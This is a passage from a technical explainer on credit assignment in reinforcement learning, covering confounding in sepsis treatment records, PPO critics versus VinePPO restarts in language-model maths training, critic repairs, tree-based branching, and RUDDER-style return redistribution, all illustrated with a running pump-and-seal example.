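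Most of that gain does not depend on the worst-case average, since the old critics reached 0.77 with the new penalty alone. In theory the worst-case average shouldn't help, because the return can only be −1 or 0 and its distribution depends only on the probability of death. With perfect estimates, both methods would rank patients in the same order, except that the worst-case average might give some patients with different risks the same score. For example, the worst 10% of runs all end in a burst whether the seal is sound or cheap, so both seals would score −1. The improvement that the worst-case average does bring must therefore come from the way the networks learn. Flags also came earlier for patients who survived, which suggests that part of the longer warning time comes from flagging patients more readily in general.

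### Blaming the treatment for the illness

Doses rose just before the first flag. The higher doses may have harmed the patients, or the doctors may have raised the doses because they saw the patients getting worse. A critic can distinguish these explanations only if the state includes whatever the doctors were reacting to.

A critic that wasn't given the seal type assigned blame to the pump's harmless inspection, and it can also assign blame to a choice that helps. Suppose a mechanic can see the seal and can fit a clamp at step 50 that halves the risk of a burst. The mechanic clamps 90% of the pumps with a cheap seal and 10% of those with a sound one. Clamped pumps burst 23% of the time and unclamped pumps 14%, so the critic assigns blame to clamping, even though it halves the risk in every pump.

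Statisticians call the seal a *confounder* because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that if the records omit a confounder, selecting the cases with a given action also changes the mix of the hidden factor among them. The error can go in either direction. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) cites models that wrongly learned that asthma protects people with pneumonia, because patients with asthma were more likely to get intensive care.

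*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in sepsis records. A standard algorithm trained on 19,275 patients from the same database tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. Both confounding and a lack of examples contribute, since almost no records show what happens to the sickest patients without treatment.

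Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, traced the same bias to the way programs group patients into states. If a group contains both very sick patients on high doses and healthier ones on low doses, the low doses will look better for everyone in it. They regrouped patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, so that patients in shock and other patients in the same group had received more similar doses, but some of the mixture remained. Their program still rated 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence level accounts only for chance variation between samples of patients. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't account for bias in the records, and doctors who have information the program lacks may well get better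 results than its scores for them imply.

This may be less of a problem for the dead-end critics, because their state, with 44 items and a memory of earlier steps, is richer than the groups in either study. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), records like these contain the most important factors in clinical decisions, but doctors probably also used information that never entered the database. One reason, given in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), is that emergency patients often have no earlier record in the hospital's system.

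Fatemi and colleagues' main answer is that survivors and non-survivors had similar critic values and similar organ failure scores before the first flag. They take this to rule out inherent differences between the groups, but it is weaker evidence than that. Lining patients up at the moment their values cross a threshold makes those values similar at that point by construction, and similar measurements reveal little about differences the critics can't measure. Elsewhere they are more careful. They note that they had not tested the method at another hospital, describe the causal relation between treatment and outcome as a subject for further work, and insist that nobody should use the flags alone to withhold care. Killian and colleagues state explicitly that they make no causal claims.

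Records can therefore establish that a flag predicts death, which may be enough for a warning to doctors. To show that a treatment caused deaths, the records must also include every factor that influenced both treatment and survival, and enough examples of the alternatives. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the list of factors is complete, so people who know the disease have to judge this. The 2020 paper on unobserved confounding shows how to calculate a range for a policy's value when the missing information affected only one decision in the sequence, and the range in its sepsis example is narrow enough to be informative. Liu and colleagues would want a randomized trial for a firm answer.

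### When the state leaves out the early choice

Confounding distorts the blame for a late choice, and information missing from the state can also erase the blame for an early one. Suppose that the input to the pump's critic includes the step number but not which seal is in place. When the program fits a cheap seal, the estimate stays at −30, because the input is the same as in a run with a sound seal. It remains there through all the irrelevant choices. The surprise appears only at the last step, where it is −70 if the pump bursts and +30 if it doesn't.

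For runs with a cheap seal, these errors average −20, which is exactly the blame the seal should get. But they come 99 steps late, and in runs with a sound seal they average +20, so they cancel out in a critic that pools the two kinds of run. One-step TD would give both seals a value of −30 at step 1, however many runs it was trained on. A Monte Carlo estimate would still give −50 and −10, because it compares whole runs and doesn't use the states in between.

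The dead-end critics learn by one-step updates, so they can link a death to an early treatment only if their state retains evidence of that treatment. The network that builds the state is trained to predict measurements four hours ahead. If a treatment doesn't affect the measurements until days later, retaining it doesn't improve the predictions in the meantime, so the network may not learn to do so. Most doses of fluid or vasopressor do affect blood pressure or urine output quickly, so this problem is probably smaller than it is for the seal. Liu and colleagues include the past 12 hours of treatment in the state, because two patients with identical measurements can be in very different condition if only one of them has been treated. Those 12 hours cover three steps, far fewer than the 99 steps back to the seal.

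Small decisions about how to represent a patient's state can change most of the treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, the figure fell to 14%.

The length of the time steps also matters. If blood pressure drops in the first hour of a four-hour window and a doctor responds in the second, both events fall in the same step and their order is lost. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and got the best overall results with one and two. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which policies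 trained on fixed windows adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. The usual tests on old records cannot reveal this problem if the records are divided into the same fixed windows.

Another approach is to set explicit safety limits instead of inferring danger from deaths. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) specifies that under its sepsis policy, blood oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92% and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. Such limits come from medical knowledge, so confounded records cannot distort them, and a breach becomes visible within hours. They only help with harms that give early signs. Limits on the pump's readings would never catch the cheap seal, because none of those readings change before the pump bursts.

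## VinePPO: testing the critics used to train language models

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used restarts to measure the critics in a standard method for training language models, and then to replace them. Each restart feeds a half-finished solution to a maths problem back to the model, and researchers count how many continuations reach the right answer. They can repeat this as often as they like because the solution is only text, whereas they can't return a patient to an earlier hour to check a critic's estimate.

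### How PPO assigns credit to each token

The standard method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. In maths training, a program checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Earlier tokens earn no reward and γ is normally 1, so a solution of several thousand tokens yields a single number.

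A second network, often about as large as the model itself, serves as the critic. It estimates V after every token, which with these rewards is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer. PPO turns the estimates into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at step t, and the weights decay as in TD(λ). When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ).

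PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To keep one batch of solutions from changing the model too much, it maximizes the average of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)

where ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds that ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, PPO has no reason to push a token with a negative advantage further down once its probability has fallen by 20%. The critic learns at the same time, by moving V(sₜ) towards Âₜ + V(sₜ). Clipping limits the size of each change, but the direction comes from Â, and therefore partly from the critic.

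### The pump with a critic stuck at −30

Suppose the pump's critic has learned only the average return, so it estimates −30 in every state. After a burst, the TD errors are 0 at the first 99 steps and −100 − (−30) = −70 at the last. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate is −70 × 0.95⁹⁹ = −0.44 for the choice of the cheap seal and −70 × 0.95 = −66.5 for the last irrelevant choice.

| Estimate | Cheap seal, step 1 | Last irrelevant choice, step 99 |
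|---|---|---|
| True advantage | −20 | 0 |
| λ = 0.95, after a burst | −0.44 | −66.5 |
| λ = 0.95, average over runs with a cheap seal | −0.12 | −19 |
| λ = 1, after a burst | −70 | −70 |
| λ = 1, average over runs with a cheap seal | −20 | −20 |

The effects of blaming the irrelevant choice mostly cancel over many runs, because both of its options receive the same −19 on average, but they add a lot of noise. The blame on the seal has the right sign but is 160 times too small, so the noise can easily hide it. Raising λ to 1 assigns the full −20 to the seal, but also to each of the 98 choices that had nothing to do with the burst.

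With a perfect critic and λ = 0.95, the seal would get about −20 whether or not there was a burst. The last irrelevant choice would still get −47.5 after a burst and +47.5 without one, because no critic can predict luck.

### Restarts in place of a critic

VinePPO removes the critic. From a state s, it has the current model continue K times and averages the final rewards:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)/K

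Â = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate from the middle of a run. It is unbiased for any K, and a larger K reduces the noise. To save computation, VinePPO divides the solution into reasoning steps and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage.

In one of the paper's examples, an early mistake gets the blame for a wrong answer. The model was given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and had to find g(4). In its second step, it set out to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. That step got an advantage of −0.6. The next three steps carried the mistake through to a wrong answer of −15, and each got an advantage of 0.

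Restarts would also assign blame correctly for the pump. Runs from the start average −30 and runs from just after the cheap seal average −50, so the seal gets −20. The average is −50 both before and after every later choice, so each of those choices gets 0.

But these are averages over many runs, and each run of the pump returns either 0 or −100. With nine restarts from each state, the estimate for the seal has a standard error of about 23, which is larger than the advantage. Reducing the standard error to 5 takes about 184 restarts from each of the two states. Scoring all 99 choices in one run, even with nine restarts per state, takes as many steps as 450 full runs. If a cheap seal burst only once in 1,000 runs, nine restarts would show no burst 99% of the time.

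### How wrong the critics were

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model first learned from worked solutions and then generated 64 solutions per training question over the run. The team tuned PPO's settings, including λ, and used the same ones for VinePPO, which ran nine restarts per state. Any difference in results should therefore come from the value estimates.

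To test the accuracy of those estimates, they restarted the larger model 256 times from each step of its MATH solutions and used the success rates as reference values. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and gradually rose to 65%. For VinePPO, the share stayed between 70% and 90% throughout. This test makes restarts look somewhat more accurate than they are. The average of nine restarts can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high share therefore implies that success was almost certain or almost impossible from most states. The critic had the same easy cases, though, and it often gave high values to hopeless states and low values to good ones.

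Training depends more on whether the critic can tell a good next step from a bad one. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance, which is 20%. The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on. The researchers suspect that it had memorized the openings of solutions, which resemble each other, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later steps. VinePPO's errors shrank because restarts become more reliable towards the end, when there is less left to go wrong.

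Explained variance, a common check on critics, would not have revealed any of this. It measures how much of the variation in values a critic captures, and these critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually considered healthy. A critic can score that high by predicting which problems are easy for the model, without identifying which step spoiled a solution.

| Model and test | PPO, % correct | VinePPO, % correct |
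|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Restarts slowed each update from 80 to 380 seconds for the small model on MATH, and from 312 to 583 seconds for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy sooner. PPO needed 9 times as many updates and 3 times as long with the small model, and 2.8 times as many updates and 1.5 times as long with the large one. Even one restart per state, which can only produce an estimate of 0 or 1, raised the small model's MATH score to 19.9%, and three raised it to 21.2%. On GSM8K, a single restart only matched the critic.

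So a very noisy but unbiased estimate can be more useful than a smooth but biased one. The critic still had some value, however. With the larger model, PPO scored 42.8% on MATH, while GRPO, which has no critic and compares each solution's score with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem, scored 36.4%.

### The case for repairing the critic

In two papers, ByteDance researchers argue that the fault lies in how people train critics. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. With the usual settings, PPO made such a model worse from the start of training, and its answers became much shorter.

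Yuan and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the critic is initialized. Developers often start with a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. It tends to give lower scores to less complete text, so the critic's estimates rise along the answer even when the reasoning isn't improving. Each rise counts as a positive TD error. Early tokens collect the most of these errors, so they look better than they are. They conclude that this bias pushes the language model towards short answers.

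*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the other part, the decay of the reward when λ is below 1. This decay affects the critic too, because the critic's training target contains the same weighted sum. For a token far from the end, that target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates, including their errors.

Each fault has a fix. *Value pretraining* trains the critic on complete returns until its errors are small, and only then starts training the model. *Decoupled GAE* uses λ = 1 for the critic and a smaller λ, such as 0.95, for the model. The critic learns directly from final outcomes, while the model's updates are less noisy than they would be with λ = 1.

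Yuan and colleagues tested both on a 32-billion-parameter model with problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. When they allowed longer answers, the repaired version reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. A version without decoupling scored 29.4%, but they give the same score for λ = 1 in both the critic and the model. So the comparison seems to show how much noisy updates to the model lower the score, and provides little evidence about decay in the critic's training.

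*VAPO* has clearer evidence on the second point. It combines the two repairs with five other changes and raises the AIME score from 5 to 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a critic. Removing only value pretraining lowered the score to 11. Removing only decoupled GAE lowered it to 33, which the paper attributes to the decaying reward. Removing any one of four changes unrelated to the critic also lowered the score, to between 46 and 55, so the lead over DAPO is not due to the critic alone.

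The remaining change, worth 15 points, adjusts λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l)

A longer answer gets a λ closer to 1, so each TD error spreads over about 5% of the answer. For the pump's 100 steps, λ would be 0.8, and the TD error from the burst would count toward the choice of seal with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The method therefore depends on the critic's estimate falling when the program fits the cheap seal, rather than on blame carried back from the end of the run. If the critic's estimate were stuck at −30, the method would do worse than the ordinary setting, so its good results suggest that the repaired critic's estimates fall early for at least some important mistakes.

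### Critics that learn only the average

Higher scores don't show how accurate the estimates are within a solution. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this accuracy in *Hista and Numca* for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 20 restarts from each of about 5,000 intermediate states, drawn from 1,000 maths problems. They kept the model fixed and trained only the critic. On problems that were new to the critic, its mean error was 0.169 with λ = 0.95 and 0.161 with λ = 1. Using the model's average score on the problem as the value of every state gave an error of 0.164.

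The critic's estimates were nearly identical to those averages, much like the pump's critic stuck at −30. Even after training on the same problems, its error fell only to 0.158 and 0.152. Some of the error in all these figures comes from the reference values, since 20 restarts give only a rough success rate, but that can't explain why the critic did no better than an average. Setting λ = 1 helped only slightly.

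Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe the same failure as "value flattening". In a 4-billion-parameter model, success rates from restarts often jumped between neighbouring points in a solution while the critic's estimates hardly moved, or moved the wrong way. They used λ = 1, so decay of the reward isn't the cause. With λ = 1, every token in a solution has the same target, the final reward R. If v₁ to v_T are the critic's estimates and v̄ is their mean, the average squared error splits into two parts:

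(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the estimates within the solution, so for any one solution the training penalizes every change in value. Over many solutions, the true values still give the lowest average error, because a change that predicts the outcome reduces the first part by more than it adds to the second. But the advantage can be small. For the pump, the average squared error is about 1,700 with the true values and 2,100 with a constant estimate of −30. Most of the error comes from luck that no critic could predict, so taking the seal into account reduces it only modestly.

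Li, Yan and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same update to the critic, because their texts differ by only one token, and that this tends to make their values more alike. They instead trained the critic on only three widely spaced points per solution. Its error about changes within a solution fell by 36% at 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, and the model's results also improved. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) keeps the critic but makes it a generative model that writes out an assessment, and reports much smaller errors than ordinary critics at every size tested. The weakness that VinePPO exposed therefore seems real but partly fixable, and restarts are still the way to check whether a fix has worked.

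### Sharing restarts in a tree

VinePPO uses its restarts only to estimate values. Tree methods, in which several runs share a beginning and then branch, also train the model on the extra runs, which makes each one less wasteful. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) works backwards from the final scores, setting the value of each branching point to the mean of its branches' values. It calculates each branch's advantage by comparing it with the other branches from the same point.

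According to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a branch from a random point takes about half as much compute as a full run. If the program completes M runs and adds N branches to each, it gets M(N + 1) outcomes with the compute of about M(1 + N/2) full runs. For example, four runs with four branches each give 20 outcomes with the compute of about 12 full runs.

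For the pump, every branch after step 1 has the same seal as the run it came from. The 16 branches improve the estimates of −50 and −10, but the comparison between the seals still depends on four original choices, and one time in eight all four will be the same. It therefore matters a great deal where the branches start, which *EPIG-Tree* (2026) calls the unresolved question. One existing method branches where the model is least certain of its next token. That would work if the program tossed a coin for the seal, but if it fitted the cheap one 99% of the time, it would be nearly certain at step 1 and the method would branch elsewhere.

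Other methods build the tree afterwards from ordinary samples. *LEAF* (2026) groups solutions whose text is identical up to a given point and compares the groups' outcomes. This requires no extra generation, but long solutions soon diverge, and the method gives no estimate for a beginning that appears in only one solution. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) also organizes sampled solutions into a tree and needs no critic.

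### When a restart is too slow or impossible

Restarts take a long time when the model is slow to choose each action. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents to play games, found that a model with 4 billion parameters needed 3 to 6 seconds to reason and choose one action. At that speed, nine restarts from every state of one pump run would take between 38 and 76 hours if they ran one after another. *ProAct* instead has a random policy finish the games, which allows more than 1,000 restarts in under 3 seconds in the puzzle game 2048. The averages then reflect random play, which makes no difference for the pump because the later choices don't matter. But in a task where a good early move helps only if skilled moves follow, random continuations can make that move look useless.

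Sometimes a restart isn't possible because nobody can reset the environment. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file changes something outside its own text, and as Zhang points out, feeding the text back to the model doesn't restore an external environment. A valid restart must also restore whatever the text leaves out, such as the wear on the pump's seal. A simulator or a saved copy of the environment can sometimes do this. A patient or a real pump has no saved copy, so a program has to assign blame using complete runs that each happened only once.

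## RUDDER: splitting a final outcome over the steps that led to it

RUDDER uses complete runs to train a network that predicts the final return from the steps so far. The reward for each step becomes the change in the prediction at that step. This moves a late penalty to the step where it first became foreseeable.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who repairs pocket watches and sells them. The repairer knows the sale price but not the costs, some of which, such as delivery, come only after the repair. If the repairer knows the average delivery cost for a brand, they can add it to the repair cost immediately, and then only need to average these sums to see whether the brand is worth repairing. Part of the delivery cost is unrelated to the brand, such as the cost of delays caused by bad weather. A network trained on past deliveries can learn to recognize such patterns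 and account for them separately, which leaves a less noisy figure for the brand.

### Moving a penalty without changing the task

Two tasks are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. Moving rewards around within an episode produces a return-equivalent task as long as each episode's total stays the same. We could replace the penalty of 100 for a burst with a penalty of 1 at every step of that run, and the sound seal would still be the better choice.

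This holds only without discounting. In the earlier example where γ = 0.98 made the cheap seal optimal, moving the late loss to step 1 would make the sound seal optimal again. That changes the task, although a designer who cares about late harm may want the change.

Most ways of moving the penalty don't make learning any easier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is 0. They prove that this is the case exactly when the expected new reward for step t is

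Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the action value in the original task. A step that leaves the expected return unchanged gets 0. The average immediate reward for an action then equals its original Q minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages stay the same. The program no longer has to pass estimates back along a chain or add up a hundred noisy rewards. It can simply average the immediate rewards for each action.

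The new reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one. This generally breaks ordinary TD learning's assumption that the current state and action alone determine the expected reward.

### Fifty points of bad luck

For the pump, the expected return is −30 at the start. It falls to −50 when the program fits a cheap seal, stays there through all the irrelevant choices, and ends at −100 if the pump bursts. Leaving out the small random rewards, the redistribution looks like this:

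| Run | Start | Choice of seal | Steps 2 to 99 | Step 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seal, burst | −30 | −20 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Cheap seal, no burst | −30 | −20 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| Sound seal, burst | −30 | +20 | 0 | −90 | −100 |
| Sound seal, no burst | −30 | +20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

(RUDDER makes no prediction before the first step, so in practice the choice of seal also carries the −30. Both seals carry it, and the gap of 40 between them is the same.)

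The cheap seal gets its correct advantage of −20 in every run, whether or not the pump bursts. The −50 at step 100 is due to chance, and the +50 in runs without a burst cancels it on average. A program that uses only immediate rewards never attributes the −50 to a choice, because there is no choice at step 100.

Many programs, however, score an action by all the rewards that come after it. After a burst, such a program would assign a penalty of 50 to each of the 98 irrelevant choices. An investigator looking at a single accident could make the same mistake, because the largest penalty in the run is two and a half times the penalty for the seal and comes right after the last valve was opened.

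### Predicting the return at every step

Nobody knows Q in advance, so RUDDER estimates the changes with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence step by step and can store information in memory cells. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives a compact version of the training loss:

(Ĝ_T − G)² + c · (1/T) Σ (Ĝₜ − G)²

G is the actual return, Ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, and c is a small weight. The first term trains the prediction at the end of the run, and the second trains the predictions along the way. The new reward for step t is Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁. These differences add up to the last prediction, and a correction after the last step adds the difference between the actual return and that prediction. If the network's input never includes the burst itself, the −50 of bad luck ends up in this correction.

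A network without memory would have to predict the return separately from each state, and each small error would create a false reward or penalty. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same unless the network stores something new, and errors in neighbouring predictions are similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary critic and failed, because returns are too noisy early in a run. Predictions near the end are easier, and training the network to make them forces it to store the early events they depend on. RUDDER solved one test task while its early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a critic's value estimates.

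However, redistribution can't extract more information than the runs contain. A predictor trained on 100 runs with each seal is as uncertain about the seals' average returns as a Monte Carlo estimate from the same runs. If bursts are rare, the predictor, like any other method, can't learn about them until one occurs in the runs. RUDDER keeps a small store of runs with large prediction errors or unusual returns and trains on them repeatedly, so the network is less likely to forget a burst that occurred only once. But bursts are far more common in the store than in reality, so the network may well overestimate the risk.

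The prediction can also change at a step that didn't cause the outcome. If the log omits the seal type, RUDDER assigns blame to the harmless inspection, as a critic would.

The guarantee about optimal policies holds despite all these errors, because the correction keeps the total reward of each run the same. But it doesn't cover a program that looks only at immediate rewards, and RUDDER's speed comes from looking only at those. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe a safer version, which uses TD learning to estimate the rewards still to come and adds them to the immediate ones. Any reward the predictor assigned to the wrong step then has to be passed back through TD learning's slow chain of updates.

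### Explaining away

A network that receives the pump's full state at step 100 can identify the seal from that state and predict −50 without using the choice at step 1. If its prediction stays at −30 until then, step 100 receives a blame of 70 after a burst, and the choice of the cheap seal receives none. The last prediction is as good as it can be, but the blame is in the wrong place. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. Later states account for the return, so the network can predict it without the earlier action that caused it.

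The second term of the loss works against this, because it also rewards correct predictions at earlier steps. The main remedy is to show the network only what has changed since the previous step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to pick up a key to open a door much later. The full state shows the key at every step after the agent picks it up, but the changes show it only at the step when that happens, so the network must store that event to predict the return. For the pump, the seal would appear only at step 1.

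The remedy assumes that the changes are statistically independent of each other, which is often untrue of harms. Suppose cheap seals begin to show wear at step 60. The wear is also a change, and it reveals the type of seal. The network can ignore step 1 and rely on the wear instead. Its prediction then drops at step 60, and the 20 is assigned to whatever the program did at that step. The absence of wear likewise reveals a sound seal. In the Atari experiments, the network also received the full current screen, which partly reintroduces the problem, and the paper attributes RUDDER's failure at the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

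### Delays of 10 to 50 steps

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on small problems with adjustable delays. The one most like the pump example is called The Choice. The agent's first action sends it into one of two branches, one of which carries a bonus. The agent then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, regardless of its actions, and each visit to a charged state changes the final reward. These changes average to zero, so the branches differ on average only by the bonus. The table shows how many episodes a program took, averaged over 100 trials, to reliably choose the better branch.

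| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |
| 50 | 3,884 | 73,243 | – |

RUDDER needed about the same number of episodes at every delay, which is impressive. But these numbers don't support the paper's claim that RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning is exponential in the delay, or its suggestion that the same is true for Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo needed about seven times as many episodes when the delay was five times as long, and Q-learning needed about seven times as many when the delay grew from 10 steps to 40. We should expect roughly proportional growth for Monte Carlo, since the variance from the random visits grows in proportion to the number of steps.

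The random visits also explain why RUDDER did so well. They are visible, so the LSTM can credit each one separately, like bad weather in the watch example, leaving only the bonus to credit to the first action. In the pump example, nearly all the noise comes from the burst, and nothing before step 100 reveals whether it will happen. RUDDER would keep this noise out of the credit given to irrelevant choices, but it would need about as many runs as a plain average to estimate the harm from the cheap seal.

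In another test, only the first two moves mattered. RUDDER again needed about 1,000 episodes whatever the delay, while Q-learning with traces needed about 15,000 at a delay of 6 and 187,000 at a delay of 20. Q-learning's growth was closer to quadratic than exponential, but the gap between it and RUDDER was still very large.

### Fifty-two Atari games

The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO and trained both versions on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play for each. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. The gains were clearest in four games they selected because the rewards come late.

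| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Bowling, the points arrive at the end of a turn that can last more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for refilling its oxygen. But with RUDDER the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero, which the paper attributes to spurious rewards. In Skiing, the subject of the next section, the score was practically the same with and without RUDDER.

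Two practical limits matter for late harms. First, to save computing time, the LSTM processed play in stretches of 512 steps, and a critic's estimate stood in for everything after that. If an action has its effect 5,000 steps later, the two never fall in the same stretch, so the blame depends on the critic again. Second, the system gave the new rewards less weight as the last prediction got worse, and no weight once the error exceeded 20% of the largest return so far. This precaution is sensible when outcomes are predictable, but in the pump example even a perfect predictor is off by 50 in every run with a cheap seal if its input doesn't include the burst, so the system would discard its rewards.

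### Fitting a reward to each step

Later methods often do without predictions along the way. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, describe a group of them that learn a reward r̂ for each state and action by least squares, minimizing

(R − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where R is the return of the whole episode. This is simple and works with any standard learning algorithm, but the loss depends only on the sum. For the pump, a charge of 50 at step 1 fits the average return with a cheap seal, and so does a charge of 0.5 at each of the 100 steps. Worse, if the final state shows the burst, a charge of 100 for that state and 0 for everything else fits every run perfectly. The method has then reproduced the delayed penalty and moved nothing.

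These methods are better suited to a different kind of delay, in which rewards build up step by step but only the total is reported. Lin and colleagues assume that the return is such a sum, and their tests fit that assumption. They hid the reward for each step in simulated movement and maze tasks and gave the total at the end. Recovering these hidden rewards is useful, but it is easier than finding the cause of a delayed consequence. The reward for moving forward depends on what the agent is doing at that moment, whereas the pump at step 1 is worse only in what will happen to it later.

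*Randomized return decomposition* makes least squares affordable for long episodes. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) introduced it, and *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) applies it to conversations. Instead of adding up all T steps, the program draws K of them at random and scales up their sum:

(R − (T/K) Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

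The scaled sum is right on average, but it varies a lot when one step carries most of the charge. Suppose the program draws 10 of the pump's 100 steps, and the whole charge of 50 is on the choice of seal. One draw in ten includes that choice and gives −500, while the others give 0. If each step carried 0.5 instead, every draw would give exactly −50. The loss therefore strongly favours spreading the blame evenly, which leaves the choice of seal with only 1% of it. An even spread suits a robot that earns a little with every stride, but it is a poor fit for harm caused by a single bad decision.

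Lin and colleagues' own method cuts each episode in two at a random point and learns a score for any stretch of steps, so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. A step's reward is the score of the episode up to and including that step, minus the score of the episode up to the step before. A second network then averages these differences into a reward that depends only on the state and action. The method can use the order of events, which plain least squares can't, and it outperformed the earlier decomposition methods on Lin and colleagues' tasks. But it can still put all the blame on a visible burst rather than on the earlier decision that caused it, because the scores add up to the return at every cut if any stretch containing the burst scores −100 and all others score 0.

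### Using what a language model already knows

All these methods have to learn from the runs alone that seals matter to pumps and log entries don't. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes some of that knowledge from a language model. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and has it write code that scores each step on several aspects of performance. GPT-4o drafts several versions, combines them into a better one, and corrects the code until it runs on sample states. A small network then learns by least squares how to turn the scores into rewards that add up to the return. On some tasks, programs trained on these rewards did better than programs trained on the true reward for every step.

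If GPT-4o wrote a score for the quality of the seal at the moment of fitting, the network would have to divide the blame among far fewer possible causes. But GPT-4o writes the code before training starts, without any accident data, so a cause it misses may never get a score.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), including RUDDER co-author Sepp Hochreiter, return to differences between action values in *RREDCoT*. They divide a language model's reasoning into segments and replace the LSTM with the model itself. Each segment's credit is the change, from before the segment to after it, in the probabilities the model assigns to the known correct answer and a reference solution. This requires no extra generation, unlike the restarts in VinePPO, but it does require a reference solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues concede that the estimates could be meaningless for problems with several very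 different solutions.

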